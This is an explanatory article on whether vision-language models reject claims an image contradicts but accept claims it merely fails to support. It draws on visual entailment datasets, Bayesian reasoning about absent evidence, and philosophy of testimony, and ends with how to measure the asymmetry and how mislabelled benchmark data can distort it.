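# Asymmetric skepticism in vision-language models: rejecting claims an image contradicts, accepting claims it does not support

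## Images, supplied claims and three possible verdicts

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and look over medical scans. Suppose someone gives a VLM a photograph of a red kettle on a stove, along with a claim about the kettle. The photograph supports the claim "the kettle is red" and contradicts "the kettle is blue". It neither supports nor contradicts "the kettle was a wedding present", because nothing in it shows who bought the kettle or why.

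Each of these sentences is a supplied claim, a statement about the image included in the model's input. A claim is supported when the image gives enough evidence to judge it true, contradicted when it gives enough evidence to judge it false, and unsupported when it gives too little evidence to judge it either way. A model shows asymmetric skepticism when it accepts unsupported claims markedly more often than contradicted ones. Such a model would reject the claim about the blue kettle and accept the one about the wedding present.

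"Asymmetric skepticism" is not an established term, and most of the relevant evidence comes from studies that use other names. The pattern is a hypothesis that needs testing, and it could easily be false for a given model, which might reject both kinds of claim or accept both. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a model that answered yes to yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays whatever the X-ray showed. Such a model would accept contradicted claims as readily as unsupported ones, so it would show no asymmetry.

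### The three verdicts

The three verdicts come from a task called visual entailment. In *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2018) adapted an older task in which a program judges whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced the first sentence with a photograph, and the program must choose "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", where neutral means that the evidence is insufficient. They did this partly because the yes-or-no questions then common in image datasets had no neutral option. A yes-or-no question about the wedding present has the same problem, since neither answer is right. Later datasets also call the neutral case "unverifiable" or "not enough information", but the idea has changed little. One prompt in *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026), for example, has a model judge whether the evidence supports a statement,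 contradicts it or is insufficient.

Unsupported claims are often less obvious than the wedding present example. *VEglue* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a picture of a girl standing near a seated boy, with a door in view. The sentence "a girl and a boy are waiting for their father" is neutral, because the picture cannot show whom they are waiting for, or even that they are waiting. It is still easy to agree with, because it mentions two children who are in the picture and adds a story that fits the scene.

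A verdict depends on both the claim and the image. In a black-and-white photograph of the same kitchen, "the kettle is red" becomes unsupported. If a gift tag with the couple's names and a wedding date hangs from the handle, the claim that the kettle was a wedding present gains some support. The verdict is also separate from whether the claim is true. The kettle may well have been a wedding present, and the person who typed the claim may have unwrapped it, which is one reason why agreeing with an unsupported claim is not always a mistake. An image contradicts "there is a cat on the windowsill" only if a viewer would have seen the cat had it been there.

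Many sentences make several claims. "The red kettle on the stove was a wedding present" makes claims about the kettle's colour, location and history. A reader can verify the first two in the image and may accept the third because the others are true. To address this, *Atomic Visual Entailment* has a language model break a sentence into small separate claims before it judges them against the image.

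### From a photograph to an answer

Software first shrinks the image if it exceeds the model's limit, then cuts it into small squares, or patches. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for Claude developers gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels. If the kitchen photograph measures 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, newer Claude models receive it at full size, as 72 × 54 = 3,888 patches. Older ones receive a copy shrunk to 1,269 by 952 pixels, or 1,564 patches. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its GPT-6 Astra model. At full size, the same photograph would need 63 × 47 = 2,961 of these, so the software would shrink it to meet the 2,500-patch limit at the "high" detail setting. Some detail can therefore be lost before the model itself processes the image.

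Next, a vision encoder turns the patches into tokens, the units that a language model works on. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and an image token is a list of numbers that stands for a small area. The encoder is a neural network that computes the numbers for each patch using the other patches as well, so the numbers for a patch of red enamel can also reflect the spout beside it. Many models then compress the result. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a component that merges each two-by-two block of features into a single token, and *ResVision* (2026) finds the same arrangement in the later Qwen3.8, where each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Google's Gemma 3 compresses further. It cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language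 Models* (2026).

Some models have no encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that puts patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication and passes the result directly to the language model.

In the last stage the language model reads the image tokens beside the text tokens and predicts an answer one token at a time. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, sets out two common ways of joining the two. One puts the image tokens into the input sequence ahead of the text. The other keeps them apart and gives the language model extra layers through which it can draw on them. *CWCD* (2026), which concerns the writing of medical reports, describes the first design, in which image and text form a single sequence. If v stands for the image tokens, u for the text that the user typed and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the answer,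 the model computes

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, u) = p(t₁ | v, u) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, u) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v, u)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the image, the user's text and the tokens before it.

The kettle's pixels enter this formula through v, the sentence about the wedding present enters through u, and both affect the same prediction. A network can learn to compare the word "blue" with the image patches that show the kettle, and a model that rejects the claim that the kettle is blue may have done this. But the standard design has no separate stage that compares the claim with the image and returns one of the three verdicts before the model answers. Any checking is learned in training, and the network may check one claim but not the next.

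*Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) tested ten openly available models that write out their reasoning before they answer, by planting one sentence at the start of that reasoning. It counted only questions that a model got right without interference. When the planted sentence had no factual content, the models still answered 94 percent of the questions about everyday scenes correctly. When it was a false statement about something plainly visible, such as the colour of a wall, they answered only 50 percent correctly, and most of their wrong answers were the ones the false sentence implied. Measurements of attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input, showed that models which adopted the false statement still attended to the object in question, but they almost never questioned the statement.

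The planted sentences were in the model's own reasoning, and the source of a claim affects how models respond to it. When Lyu and colleagues moved the same sentences into the user's message, Kimi-VL resisted them far more often and Gemma 4 26B far less often. The image also contradicted the planted sentences, so the result doesn't directly show how models treat unsupported claims, such as the one about wedding presents. It is evidence against assuming that models reliably reject claims an image contradicts.

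Developers can add the missing stage themselves. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Ungroundable*, built a system in which one model answers a question about an image and another, which does not see the answer, checks whether the thing in question is there. On a benchmark where 27 percent of the questions ask about something absent, the system scored 54.65, against 45.53 for the best published system, and most of the gain came from those questions. They again involve claims that the image contradicts, but the result suggests that the answering model had not been doing this check on its own.

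### How a claim reaches the model

The simplest way to supply a claim is to assert it, as in "this kettle was a wedding present", perhaps followed by a request for help describing the kettle. With a leading question ("the kettle was a wedding present, wasn't it?"), the speaker asks whether the claim is true but shows which answer they expect.

A claim is harder to notice when a question presupposes it. Suppose an image shows a cat curled up so that its neck is hidden. "What colour is the cat's collar?" presupposes that the cat has a collar, and a model that names any colour accepts that claim. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) separates such questions from direct questions about whether an object is present. "Is the cat wearing a collar?" asks the model to judge the claim, but with the colour question the model has to notice unprompted that the image doesn't show whether there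 is a collar.

Researchers have built many tests around presuppositions, but most use claims that the image contradicts. *MMOOC* (2026) distinguishes questions about an absent thing, such as what the dog is holding in a picture without a dog, from questions that give a real thing a false attribute, such as the colour of a man's hat when the man is bareheaded. In *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), a question presupposes a bicycle when the picture shows a scooter, and several models describe the bicycle anyway. The sleeping cat differs from these cases because the picture does not show whether it has a collar. A model that replies "the cat has no collar" is therefore making an unsupported claim, as is one that replies "green". Results from tests with contradicted claims may not carry over to cases like this.

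Claims can also come from text that isn't a question. A photograph may have a wrong caption, and *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses captions that describe a different scene from the one in the image. Software may also look up a document and attach it. The chest X-ray system in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) routinely receives the patient's most recent earlier X-ray and its report, because radiologists work that way too. An old report is useful, but it can mention things that the new image does not show.

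A wrong sentence in an attached note can make a model misread an X-ray it would otherwise read correctly. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, gave ten models misleading text that conflicted with the X-ray and no option to abstain. On average, the models misread 46 to 78 percent of the X-rays they had read correctly from the image alone, depending on the kind of text.

### What a model can do with a claim

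Five kinds of response are possible, and the wedding present shows how they differ.

| Response | Example | Does it accept the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm | "Yes, it was a wedding present." | Yes |
| Build on | "A gift like that is worth descaling every month." | Yes |
| Deny | "No, it was not a wedding present." | No, but the photograph does not show this either |
| Abstain | "The photograph does not show where the kettle came from." | No |
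| Hedge | "It may well have been." | Depends on the scoring rule |

Building on a claim counts as accepting it because the answer assumes the claim is true without noting that the image does not show it. A test that looks only for the word "yes" will miss this kind of acceptance. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) accounts for it and includes questions that ask whether an absent object is to the left or right of a real one. Its grading instructions mark an answer wrong if it picks a side without pointing out that the object is absent.

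A model should deny the claim about the blue kettle but not the one about the wedding present. A test that counted only acceptances would make a model that denies everything it cannot confirm look careful.

Hedged answers are hard to classify. "It may well have been" commits the model to very little, but it leans toward the claim and leaves out that the photograph doesn't support it. "It may well have been, though the photograph doesn't show it" is close to abstaining. Studies that classify such answers differently can report different acceptance rates for the same model. Developers' choices also affect how much a model hedges. Google DeepMind included examples that encourage hedging and refusals when it trained Gemma 4, and reports that they improved the models' factual accuracy scores without harming other results.

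A model can also reach the right answer without mentioning the claim. Asked to describe the blue kettle, it might simply describe a red one. Lyu and colleagues found that more than half of the recoveries they examined left the claim unmentioned in this way. The person can at least notice that the colours disagree when the image contradicts the claim. But an unsupported claim has no correct alternative for the model to substitute, so if a description of the kettle never mentions the wedding, the person can't tell whether the model accepted the claim or ignored it.

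## When a missing sign counts against a claim, and when a speaker's word is enough

Someone says there is a cat in a living room, but a photograph of the room shows no cat. Whether the photograph contradicts the claim or merely fails to support it depends on how likely a cat in the room would be to appear in the photograph. Not seeing a cat is good evidence against the claim if the photograph is a wide shot of a bare room, but hardly any evidence if it is a close-up of a rug.

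### Evidence from not seeing something

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on this. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that a viewer sees no cat in the photograph. Let d be the probability that the viewer would see the cat if it were in the room. If the cat is there, the viewer misses it with probability 1 − d. If there is no cat, the viewer is certain not to see one, assuming the viewer never mistakes something else for a cat. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − d.

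Suppose the family's cat spends 30 percent of its time in this room. The prior, which is the probability that the cat is there before anyone looks at the photograph, is then 0.30. This gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Not seeing the cat multiplies the odds by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the photograph would show the cat if it were in the room. In a sharp photograph of almost the whole room, d might be 0.95, so the odds fall to 0.021 and the probability to about 0.02. In a photograph of one corner, d might be 0.2, so the odds fall only to 0.343 and the probability to about 0.26. If the photograph shows only the ceiling, d is 0 and the probability stays at 0.30.

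The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly true only of the photograph of the ceiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in an essay on Read the Sequences. The prior is the average of the probabilities a viewer could end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If seeing a cat would raise the probability, not seeing one has to lower it. With the sharp photograph, the viewer has a 0.285 chance of seeing the cat, which would raise the probability to 1, and a 0.715 chance of not seeing it, which would lower the probability to 0.021. The weighted average of 1 and 0.021 is 0.30, the prior. But the drop can be tiny when the cat was unlikely to show up in the photograph anyway, and the slogan is then a fair rule of thumb.

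Small drops in probability can add up. Four photographs taken at the same moment, each showing a different corner with d = 0.2, give a combined d of 0.8 and lower the probability to 0.08. Four photographs of the same corner leave it at 0.26.

*The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference* discusses the general condition that makes such reasoning reliable, which the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls "epistemic coverage". Roughly, a source covers a subject if, for most claims about it, someone relying on the source will have evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. The sharp photograph covers large objects on the open floor, but not the contents of the drawers.

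A claim can also be improbable without the image contradicting it, because an image contradicts a claim only if it lowers the claim's odds far enough. "The cat's name is Bartholomew" is probably false because few cats have that name, but a photograph of the cat doesn't make it any less likely. A model that replies "no, the photograph shows that it isn't" is therefore wrong about what the photograph shows, even if the cat has another name.

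### Five reasons an image leaves a claim open

An image provides little or no evidence for or against a claim when the likelihood ratio is 1 or very close to it. The photograph of the red kettle has an example of each of several reasons this can happen.

| Why the photograph doesn't settle the claim | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Out of frame | "There is a fridge opposite the stove." | A wider photograph |
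| Hidden | "The kettle is full." | A look under the lid |
| Too small or blurred | "The dial on the stove points to 4." | A closer or sharper photograph |
| Before or after the moment | "The kettle boiled ten minutes ago." | A video |
| Invisible in principle | "The kettle was a wedding present." | The owner, or a receipt |

A model's reason for abstaining should affect what it says. Asking for a sharper photograph makes sense if the question is about the dial, but a sharper photograph won't show who bought the kettle. Names, motives and family history aren't visible either, and a photograph can give only indirect evidence of them, such as a gift tag. Claims about the past are easier to assess because events leave traces. For example, steam from the spout would be evidence that the kettle had boiled recently.

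Framing, obstruction and blur are matters of degree, and their effects multiply. Suppose a cat in the living room has a 0.5 chance of being in the frame, a cat in the frame has a 0.6 chance of not being hidden by furniture, and a cat that is in the frame and not hidden has a 0.9 chance of being large and sharp enough to recognise. The chance of seeing the cat if it is there is then d = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, and not seeing it lowers the probability that it is there only from 0.30 to 0.24. Three obstacles that are not severe individually can together make the photograph nearly useless for ruling out a cat.

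The value of d also depends on who is looking. If a person would spot the cat with probability 0.95, but a model overlooks 40 percent of the cats a person would spot, then d for the model is 0.57. If the model sees no cat, the probability of the claim falls only to 0.16, compared with 0.02 if a person sees none. The image contradicts the claim for a viewer with good eyesight, but a model that took its own miss rate into account would be less sure. A model that doesn't use the image has a d of 0, even for a cat in the middle of the rug.

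### A dog in an apparently empty room

Some claims are hard to classify as contradicted or unsupported. Suppose someone says "there is a dog" about a photograph of an apparently empty room. If this means that a dog is visible in the photograph, the photograph contradicts it. If it means that the household has a dog, the photograph gives little evidence either way. A water bowl or a lead on a hook would support the claim, but many dog owners have rooms with neither.

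The natural reading is that there is a dog in the room, and then the answer depends on how likely the dog is to be visible. With the same prior of 0.30, if the dog is a Great Dane, d might be 0.95, and the probability falls to 0.02. If it is a terrier that is hidden behind the sofa for 40 percent of the time it is in the room, d is 0.6 and the probability falls to 0.15. That is half the prior, so the photograph is real evidence against the claim, but few people would call a claim false when it still has about a one in seven chance of being true.

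The same photograph that counts against the claim that the dog is in the room slightly favours a more specific claim, "the dog is behind the sofa". The probability of the specific claim was 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 before anyone looked, and it is 0.15 afterwards, because the photograph has ruled out every other place in the room. Neither change is large enough to settle either claim, so "unsupported" is the right label for both.

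Whoever writes the labels has to choose how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as contradicted, because Bayes' rule doesn't set that cut-off. Two careful people could therefore label the terrier differently.

### The speaker as a witness

The calculations so far leave out one piece of evidence, which is that somebody said the cat was there. Suppose a person is nine times more likely to say "there is a cat in the room" when there is one than when there isn't. The speaker's word then multiplies the odds that the cat is there by 9, on top of the effect of the photograph.

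| Photograph | d | Probability of a cat from the photograph alone | Probability with the speaker's word added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole room | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| One corner | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Ceiling only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

A model that accepts the speaker's claim will probably be right with the photograph of the ceiling and probably wrong with the sharp photograph of the room, even though the speaker is equally reliable in both cases. For the odds to be even with the sharp photograph, the speaker would have to be about 47 times more likely to make the claim if the cat were there than if it weren't.

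A careful listener who could see the photograph would accept unsupported claims from a reliable speaker more often than contradicted ones, so a higher acceptance rate for unsupported claims doesn't by itself show that a model reasons badly. It would be more worrying if the model accepted such claims as readily from unreliable sources as from reliable ones, or described them as confirmed by the image.

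Multiplying by 9 is justified only if the speaker has a source of knowledge other than the photograph, such as having been in the room. If a person is guessing from the same photograph, or software wrote a caption from it, their words add little for a viewer who has already examined the image. The form of the sentence also matters. Someone who has a cat in the room is about as likely to ask "Is there a cat in the room?" as someone who doesn't, so the question's likelihood ratio is near 1. The ratio for "There's a cat in the room, isn't there?" is probably between those of a neutral question and an assertion.

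The prior matters too. If someone says there is a tiger in the room, and the prior is one in a million, a ratio of 9 raises the probability to only nine in a million. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made the same point in *Of Miracles*. He argued that people trust testimony because experience shows that it usually matches the facts, and that experience of how the world works can outweigh testimony. He concluded that testimony could establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Hume also listed ordinary reasons to discount a witness, such as a doubtful character, an interest in the claim, or a manner that is too hesitant or too vehement.

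Hume drew a distinction similar to the one between contradicted and unsupported claims when he discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Freezing was "not contrary to his experience", since he had never been anywhere cold enough to observe it, but it was not much like anything he had seen. Hume thought the prince was right to require very strong testimony. A claim that the evidence doesn't contradict can still be strange enough to need more than one person's word.

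### Is accepting an unsupported claim a mistake?

The case against accepting unsupported claims has four premises:

1. The image gives too little evidence to judge the claim true or false.
2. The model has no other evidence for the claim.
3. A model should affirm a claim only if it has enough evidence for it.
4. Answering as if a claim were true amounts to affirming it.

If all four premises hold, a model that affirms an unsupported claim or builds on it makes a mistake. The premise about the image is true by definition. Philosophers have argued about versions of the other three for centuries, mostly with human listeners in mind.

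The premise that the model has no other evidence is false whenever the speaker's word is informative, as it is for the cat. Someone who follows Hume will say that the listener needs grounds for thinking the speaker's word is informative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. One version requires evidence that people's statements are generally true. The philosopher Tony Coady objected that nobody could collect such evidence. Most people have verified only a tiny share of what others have told them about history or medicine, and they usually check one person's word by relying on another's.

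Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts that this general project looks hopeless but defends a more modest one, in which a listener needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. A trustworthy speaker is sincere and also competent on the matter, meaning that if the speaker sincerely asserted the claim, it would be true. Listeners may assume sincerity as long as they stay alert for signs of deceit. They may assume competence on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work or what they had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, listeners need specific reasons to think that the speaker knows.

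Some philosophers reject the premise that affirming a claim requires enough evidence. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, held that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them, and that they are entitled to rely on both. Tyler Burge defended a modern version, the Acceptance Principle, under which a person who understands what someone presents as true may accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, illustrates the principle with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. The listener has no particular evidence about whether she is trustworthy, but on Burge's view it is reasonable to believe her.

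Fricker replies that a blanket right to believe strangers without assessing them would license gullibility. On subjects where false statements are common, "someone said so" is a poor reason for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases that support the same objection. In one, someone reads a post by an anonymous blogger. In the other, someone reads a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently in English, which records that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason either to doubt the notebook or to trust it, and believing it seems irrational.

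Fricker's own position has difficulties. Young children learn from their parents before they can have much evidence that their parents are reliable, and a traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to follow them. Fricker also assumes that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner. However, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) reviewed research on lie detection and concluded that people find it hard to detect lies from non-verbal behaviour, even with training and even when the liar is three years old.

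For VLMs, the two views differ mainly on text of unknown origin, such as a caption from an unfamiliar website. Burge's Acceptance Principle would let a model accept the caption unless something counted against it, while Fricker would require some reason to think that the caption's author knew it was true. Fricker's requirement seems better here. Graham argues that Burge failed to show that the Acceptance Principle follows from the nature of reason alone. If the principle rests on contingent facts about how honest and well informed people usually are, whether it extends to stray captions depends on how accurate those captions are. A model also has less evidence than a listener in conversation, because it usually receives a typed sentence without a face or tone of voice. It has to rely on who the speaker appears to be, what they could know and how plausible the claim is.

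### Going along with a presupposition

The remaining premise is that answering as if a claim were true amounts to affirming it. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, gives a reason to doubt this. People in a conversation take some things for granted, sincerely or just for the sake of argument. If someone says "all Fred's children are asleep" and nobody has mentioned that Fred has children, the listeners usually just start taking it for granted that he does. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation: listeners adopt the presupposition a remark requires, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects.

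A model may be doing something similar when it answers a question about a kettle without questioning whether the kettle was a wedding present. If a person writes "this kettle was a wedding present, how do I descale it?", a good answer explains how to descale it, and that advice doesn't depend on where the kettle came from. Pointing out that the photograph doesn't establish the kettle's origin would be accurate but tiresome.

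A handout for MIT's *Philosophy of Language* course notes that a listener may accommodate a presupposition when they have no belief about the matter, and raises the question of whether they would also give up an existing belief to accommodate one. If people accommodate only in the first case, ordinary conversation would produce something like asymmetric skepticism. A listener would accept "Fred's children" if they knew nothing about Fred's family, but object if they knew that he had no children.

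Accommodation also changes only what the participants take for granted. Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't change the count to four. The contents of a photograph are like that count. Asking what colour the cat's collar is can lead two people to talk as though the cat had one, but it can't change whether the cat has one. Accommodation doesn't supply the colour either, so a model that answers "green" has invented it.

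### Why people might catch contradictions more easily

Sperber and colleagues argue that people manage this in practice through a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which protect them against misinformation from others. People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others, as long as they don't trust blindly. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still casually watch where everyone is going, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly.

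Some psychologists have claimed that people automatically believe whatever they understand and can reject it only afterwards. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read sentences such as "a Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal "false" tended to remember the sentence as true. Sperber and colleagues doubt that this shows automatic belief, because the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In a later study, the effect disappeared with sentences whose falsity would matter to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father". Sperber and colleagues think that understanding a claim involves only tentative trust, which becomes acceptance if the listener, through vigilance, finds no reason for doubt.

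People can be vigilant about the source of a claim, by considering whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, or about its content. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people assess content largely by noticing when it conflicts with beliefs that came to mind as they interpreted it. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, a listener who thought Gil was a doctor will notice the conflict, since hardly anyone qualifies so young.

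This mechanism would work much better on contradicted claims than on unsupported ones. A listener who looks only for inconsistencies will reject "The kettle is blue" on seeing a red kettle, but will accept "The kettle was a wedding present" because nothing in the photograph conflicts with it. To question the second claim, the listener has to think about the speaker or notice that the photograph could not have shown such a thing. Sperber and colleagues wrote about people, so their account is not evidence that VLMs have a similar mechanism, but it shows how a listener could be good at catching contradictions and still have no way to notice missing evidence.

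### Accepting a claim and attributing it to the image

A model can be right to accept a claim and still be wrong to say that the image shows it. Sperber and colleagues give an example based on the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between telling and showing. If someone takes a seashell out of their pocket, others believe the person has one because they see it. If the person only says "I have a seashell in my pocket", others believe it because the person said so. The belief is the same in both cases, but a listener who later learns that the person is a habitual liar should reconsider it only in the second.

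Fricker argues that any account of testimony has to separate the evidence a listener already had from the evidence the speaker's assertion adds. For a VLM, that means separating the image from the supplied claim. A model that answers "The cat may be just out of shot" is accepting the speaker's claim as a possibility. If it answers "I can see the cat", it is reporting an observation, and that report is false if no cat is visible, even if there was a cat behind the camera.

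Whether a short answer accepts a claim or attributes it to the image often depends on the question. A model that answers "yes" to "was this kettle a wedding present?" accepts the claim. If the question is "does the photograph show that this kettle was a wedding present?", "yes" is wrong, however trustworthy the speaker, because it attributes the claim to the image. The instructions for a visual entailment task cover only the image, so a model that answers "entailment" because the claim is probably true has misapplied the label.

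False attribution also leads people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a user half remembers that the cat was in the living room and gives a model the photograph of the ceiling. The user's memory has a likelihood ratio of 9, which justifies a probability of 0.79. The model replies "yes, there is a cat in this photograph", having taken the idea from the user's message. If the user treats this reply as an independent observation with the same ratio, the probability rises to 0.97, even though the user has learned nothing new about the cat. If the model had replied "I can't see a cat here, but you may well be right", the probability would have stayed at 0.79.

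### "This is my sister Anna" and "the tumour is in the left lobe"

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what happens if it is false. Let F be the cost of accepting a false claim and W the cost of withholding acceptance from a true one. If p is the probability that the claim is true, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and withholding acceptance has an expected cost of p × W. Accepting is the better choice when

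p > F / (F + W)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.99 if accepting a false claim is 99 times worse. The speaker's word about the cat, together with the photograph of the ceiling, gave a probability of 0.79, which is high enough to accept the claim in the first case but far too low in the second.

Suppose someone gives a model a holiday photograph, says "this is my sister Anna", and asks for a caption. The photograph can't confirm the woman's name or whose sister she is. But people nearly always know who their sisters are, so this is one of the everyday matters on which Fricker allows listeners to assume that a speaker is competent. A mistake would probably lead to nothing worse than a bad caption. "Anna on the beach" is a good answer, and asking for proof would be unreasonable. The model would go wrong only if it claimed to recognise a family resemblance that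 it could not see, or if it accepted the claim when the context gave it reason to suspect that the speaker was using the story to identify a stranger.

The writer's word is not enough when "The tumour is in the left lobe" is typed beside a scan of a liver. The writer may be a surgeon with a biopsy report or a patient trying to remember a phone call. People often confuse left and right, and someone may plan an operation based on the answer. The sentence also assumes that there is a tumour, which the scan may not establish either. Most importantly, people usually show a model the scan to get evidence that doesn't depend on the note. If the scan shows the left lobe clearly and the tumour would be visible if it were there, its absence is strong evidence against the note, and the model should report the conflict. If the scan doesn't include the left lobe, the model should say that it can't confirm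 the location, which comes only from the note.

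## Measuring the difference with three labels

A test for asymmetric skepticism compares how often a model accepts claims the image contradicts with how often it accepts claims the image does not support, so it needs many claims of each kind. Visual entailment makes acceptances easy to count because the model accepts a claim by answering "entailment", denies it by answering "contradiction" and abstains by answering "neutral".

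### Three acceptance rates

Let S, U and C stand for the percentages of supported, unsupported and contradicted claims that a model accepts. The asymmetry is

U − C

If a model accepts 60 of 100 unsupported claims and 5 of 100 contradicted ones, its asymmetry is 55 percentage points. This number isn't enough by itself, as four invented models show.

| Invented model | S | U | C | U − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
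| Careful | 95 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 95 | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Always says yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these models have an asymmetry of zero, but only the careful one uses the image. High values of U and C identify the model that always says yes. The model that always says no does slightly better than the careful one on both U and C, so only S distinguishes it as a model that rejects everything.

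A weaker tendency to say yes is harder to notice. Suppose the asymmetric model accepts a fraction b of claims without considering them and treats the rest as before. Its asymmetry shrinks to (1 − b) × (U − C). If b is 0.5, U rises from 60 to 80 and C from 5 to 52.5, so the asymmetry falls from 55 points to 27.5. The model appears to have improved by this measure even though it now rejects fewer false claims.

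A readiness to say yes can also increase the asymmetry. Suppose a model scores how well each claim fits the image and accepts any claim above a cut-off. The scores for contradicted, unsupported and supported claims follow bell curves with averages of 0, 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 1.5 gives an asymmetry of 24 points. Lowering it to 0.5 makes the model accept many more unsupported claims and raises the asymmetry to 38 points. Lowering it to −1 makes the model accept most contradicted claims too, and the asymmetry drops to 14 points. The model's ability to distinguish the three kinds of claim doesn't change. Its growing leniency shows in S, the acceptance rate for supported claims, which rises from 69 to 93 to almost 100 percent.

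A yes-or-no format causes a different distortion. Suppose that a model with three options accepts 10 of 100 unsupported claims, abstains on the other 90, and accepts 5 of 100 contradicted claims, so its asymmetry is 5 points. If the test allows only "yes" and "no" and the model says yes to half of those 90 claims, U becomes 55 and the asymmetry rises to 50 points, although the model understands the images as well as before. If it says no to all 90, the asymmetry stays at 5, but nobody can tell whether "no" means that the image contradicts the claim or that it doesn't show enough to decide.

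Studies often report recall, the share of claims of one kind that a model labels correctly. But a model can have higher recall on one kind of claim than on another and still wrongly accept the first kind more often. Suppose a model labels 100 claims of each kind as follows.

| Correct label | Model says "entailment" | Model says "neutral" | Model says "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 | 60 | 0 |
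| Contradiction | 10 | 70 | 20 |

The model accepts 40 percent of the neutral claims but only 10 percent of the contradicted ones, even though its recall is higher for neutral claims (60 percent) than for contradicted ones (20 percent). Recall is low for contradicted claims because the model usually labels them neutral, which is an error but not an acceptance.

### Labels that came from captions

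Xie and colleagues built their visual entailment dataset, SNLI-VE, from the text dataset SNLI, in which each pair consists of a photograph's caption and a second sentence. They replaced the captions with the photographs but kept SNLI's labels. The entailment labels remain correct, since whatever follows from an accurate caption is also true of the photograph. But a photograph shows more than its caption mentions, and the extra detail can show that a sentence labeled neutral is true or false. They recognized that some neutral and contradiction labels might change, but expected the effect to be tolerable.

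It was large for neutral labels. *e-ViL* (2021) gives the example of the caption "A man and woman getting married" and the sentence "A man and woman inside a church". The caption doesn't say where the wedding took place, so the label is neutral. Another caption for the same photograph describes an open-air wedding, so the photograph contradicts the sentence.

In *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) checked 150 neutral examples by hand and found that about 31 percent of the labels were wrong, in line with an earlier estimate from another sample. They then had crowd workers relabel the neutral examples in the validation and test sets. About 62 percent stayed neutral, 21 percent became contradictions and 17 percent became entailments. *e-ViL*, which updated the dataset, reports that 39 percent of the neutral labels changed. Error rates for the other two labels were around 1 percent.

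These errors can create an asymmetry where none exists. A model that judged every claim correctly would accept the 17 percent of "neutral" claims that the photographs in fact support, and almost none of the claims labelled as contradictions. On the original labels, it would show an asymmetry of about 17 points even though it accepted no unsupported claims.

Relabelling doesn't remove all doubt about the labels. *e-SNLI-VE* reports that three of its authors independently labelled 100 random examples and all agreed on only 54. They disagreed about whether a face looked sad, whether a sign was ugly and how many people make a place "crowded". When Do and colleagues checked 150 of the examples that workers had relabelled, they disagreed with 12 percent of the new labels, mostly because the examples were ambiguous.

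A model can also guess some of the labels without seeing the image. Xie and colleagues trained one on the sentences alone, and it chose the right label 67 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for their best model with images. Length is one likely clue. When *Atomic Visual Entailment* split the sentences into separate facts, 27 percent of the sentences with one fact were neutral, compared with about half of those with three or more. People who write neutral sentences often add details, so a model that does poorly on long sentences will do worst on neutral ones.

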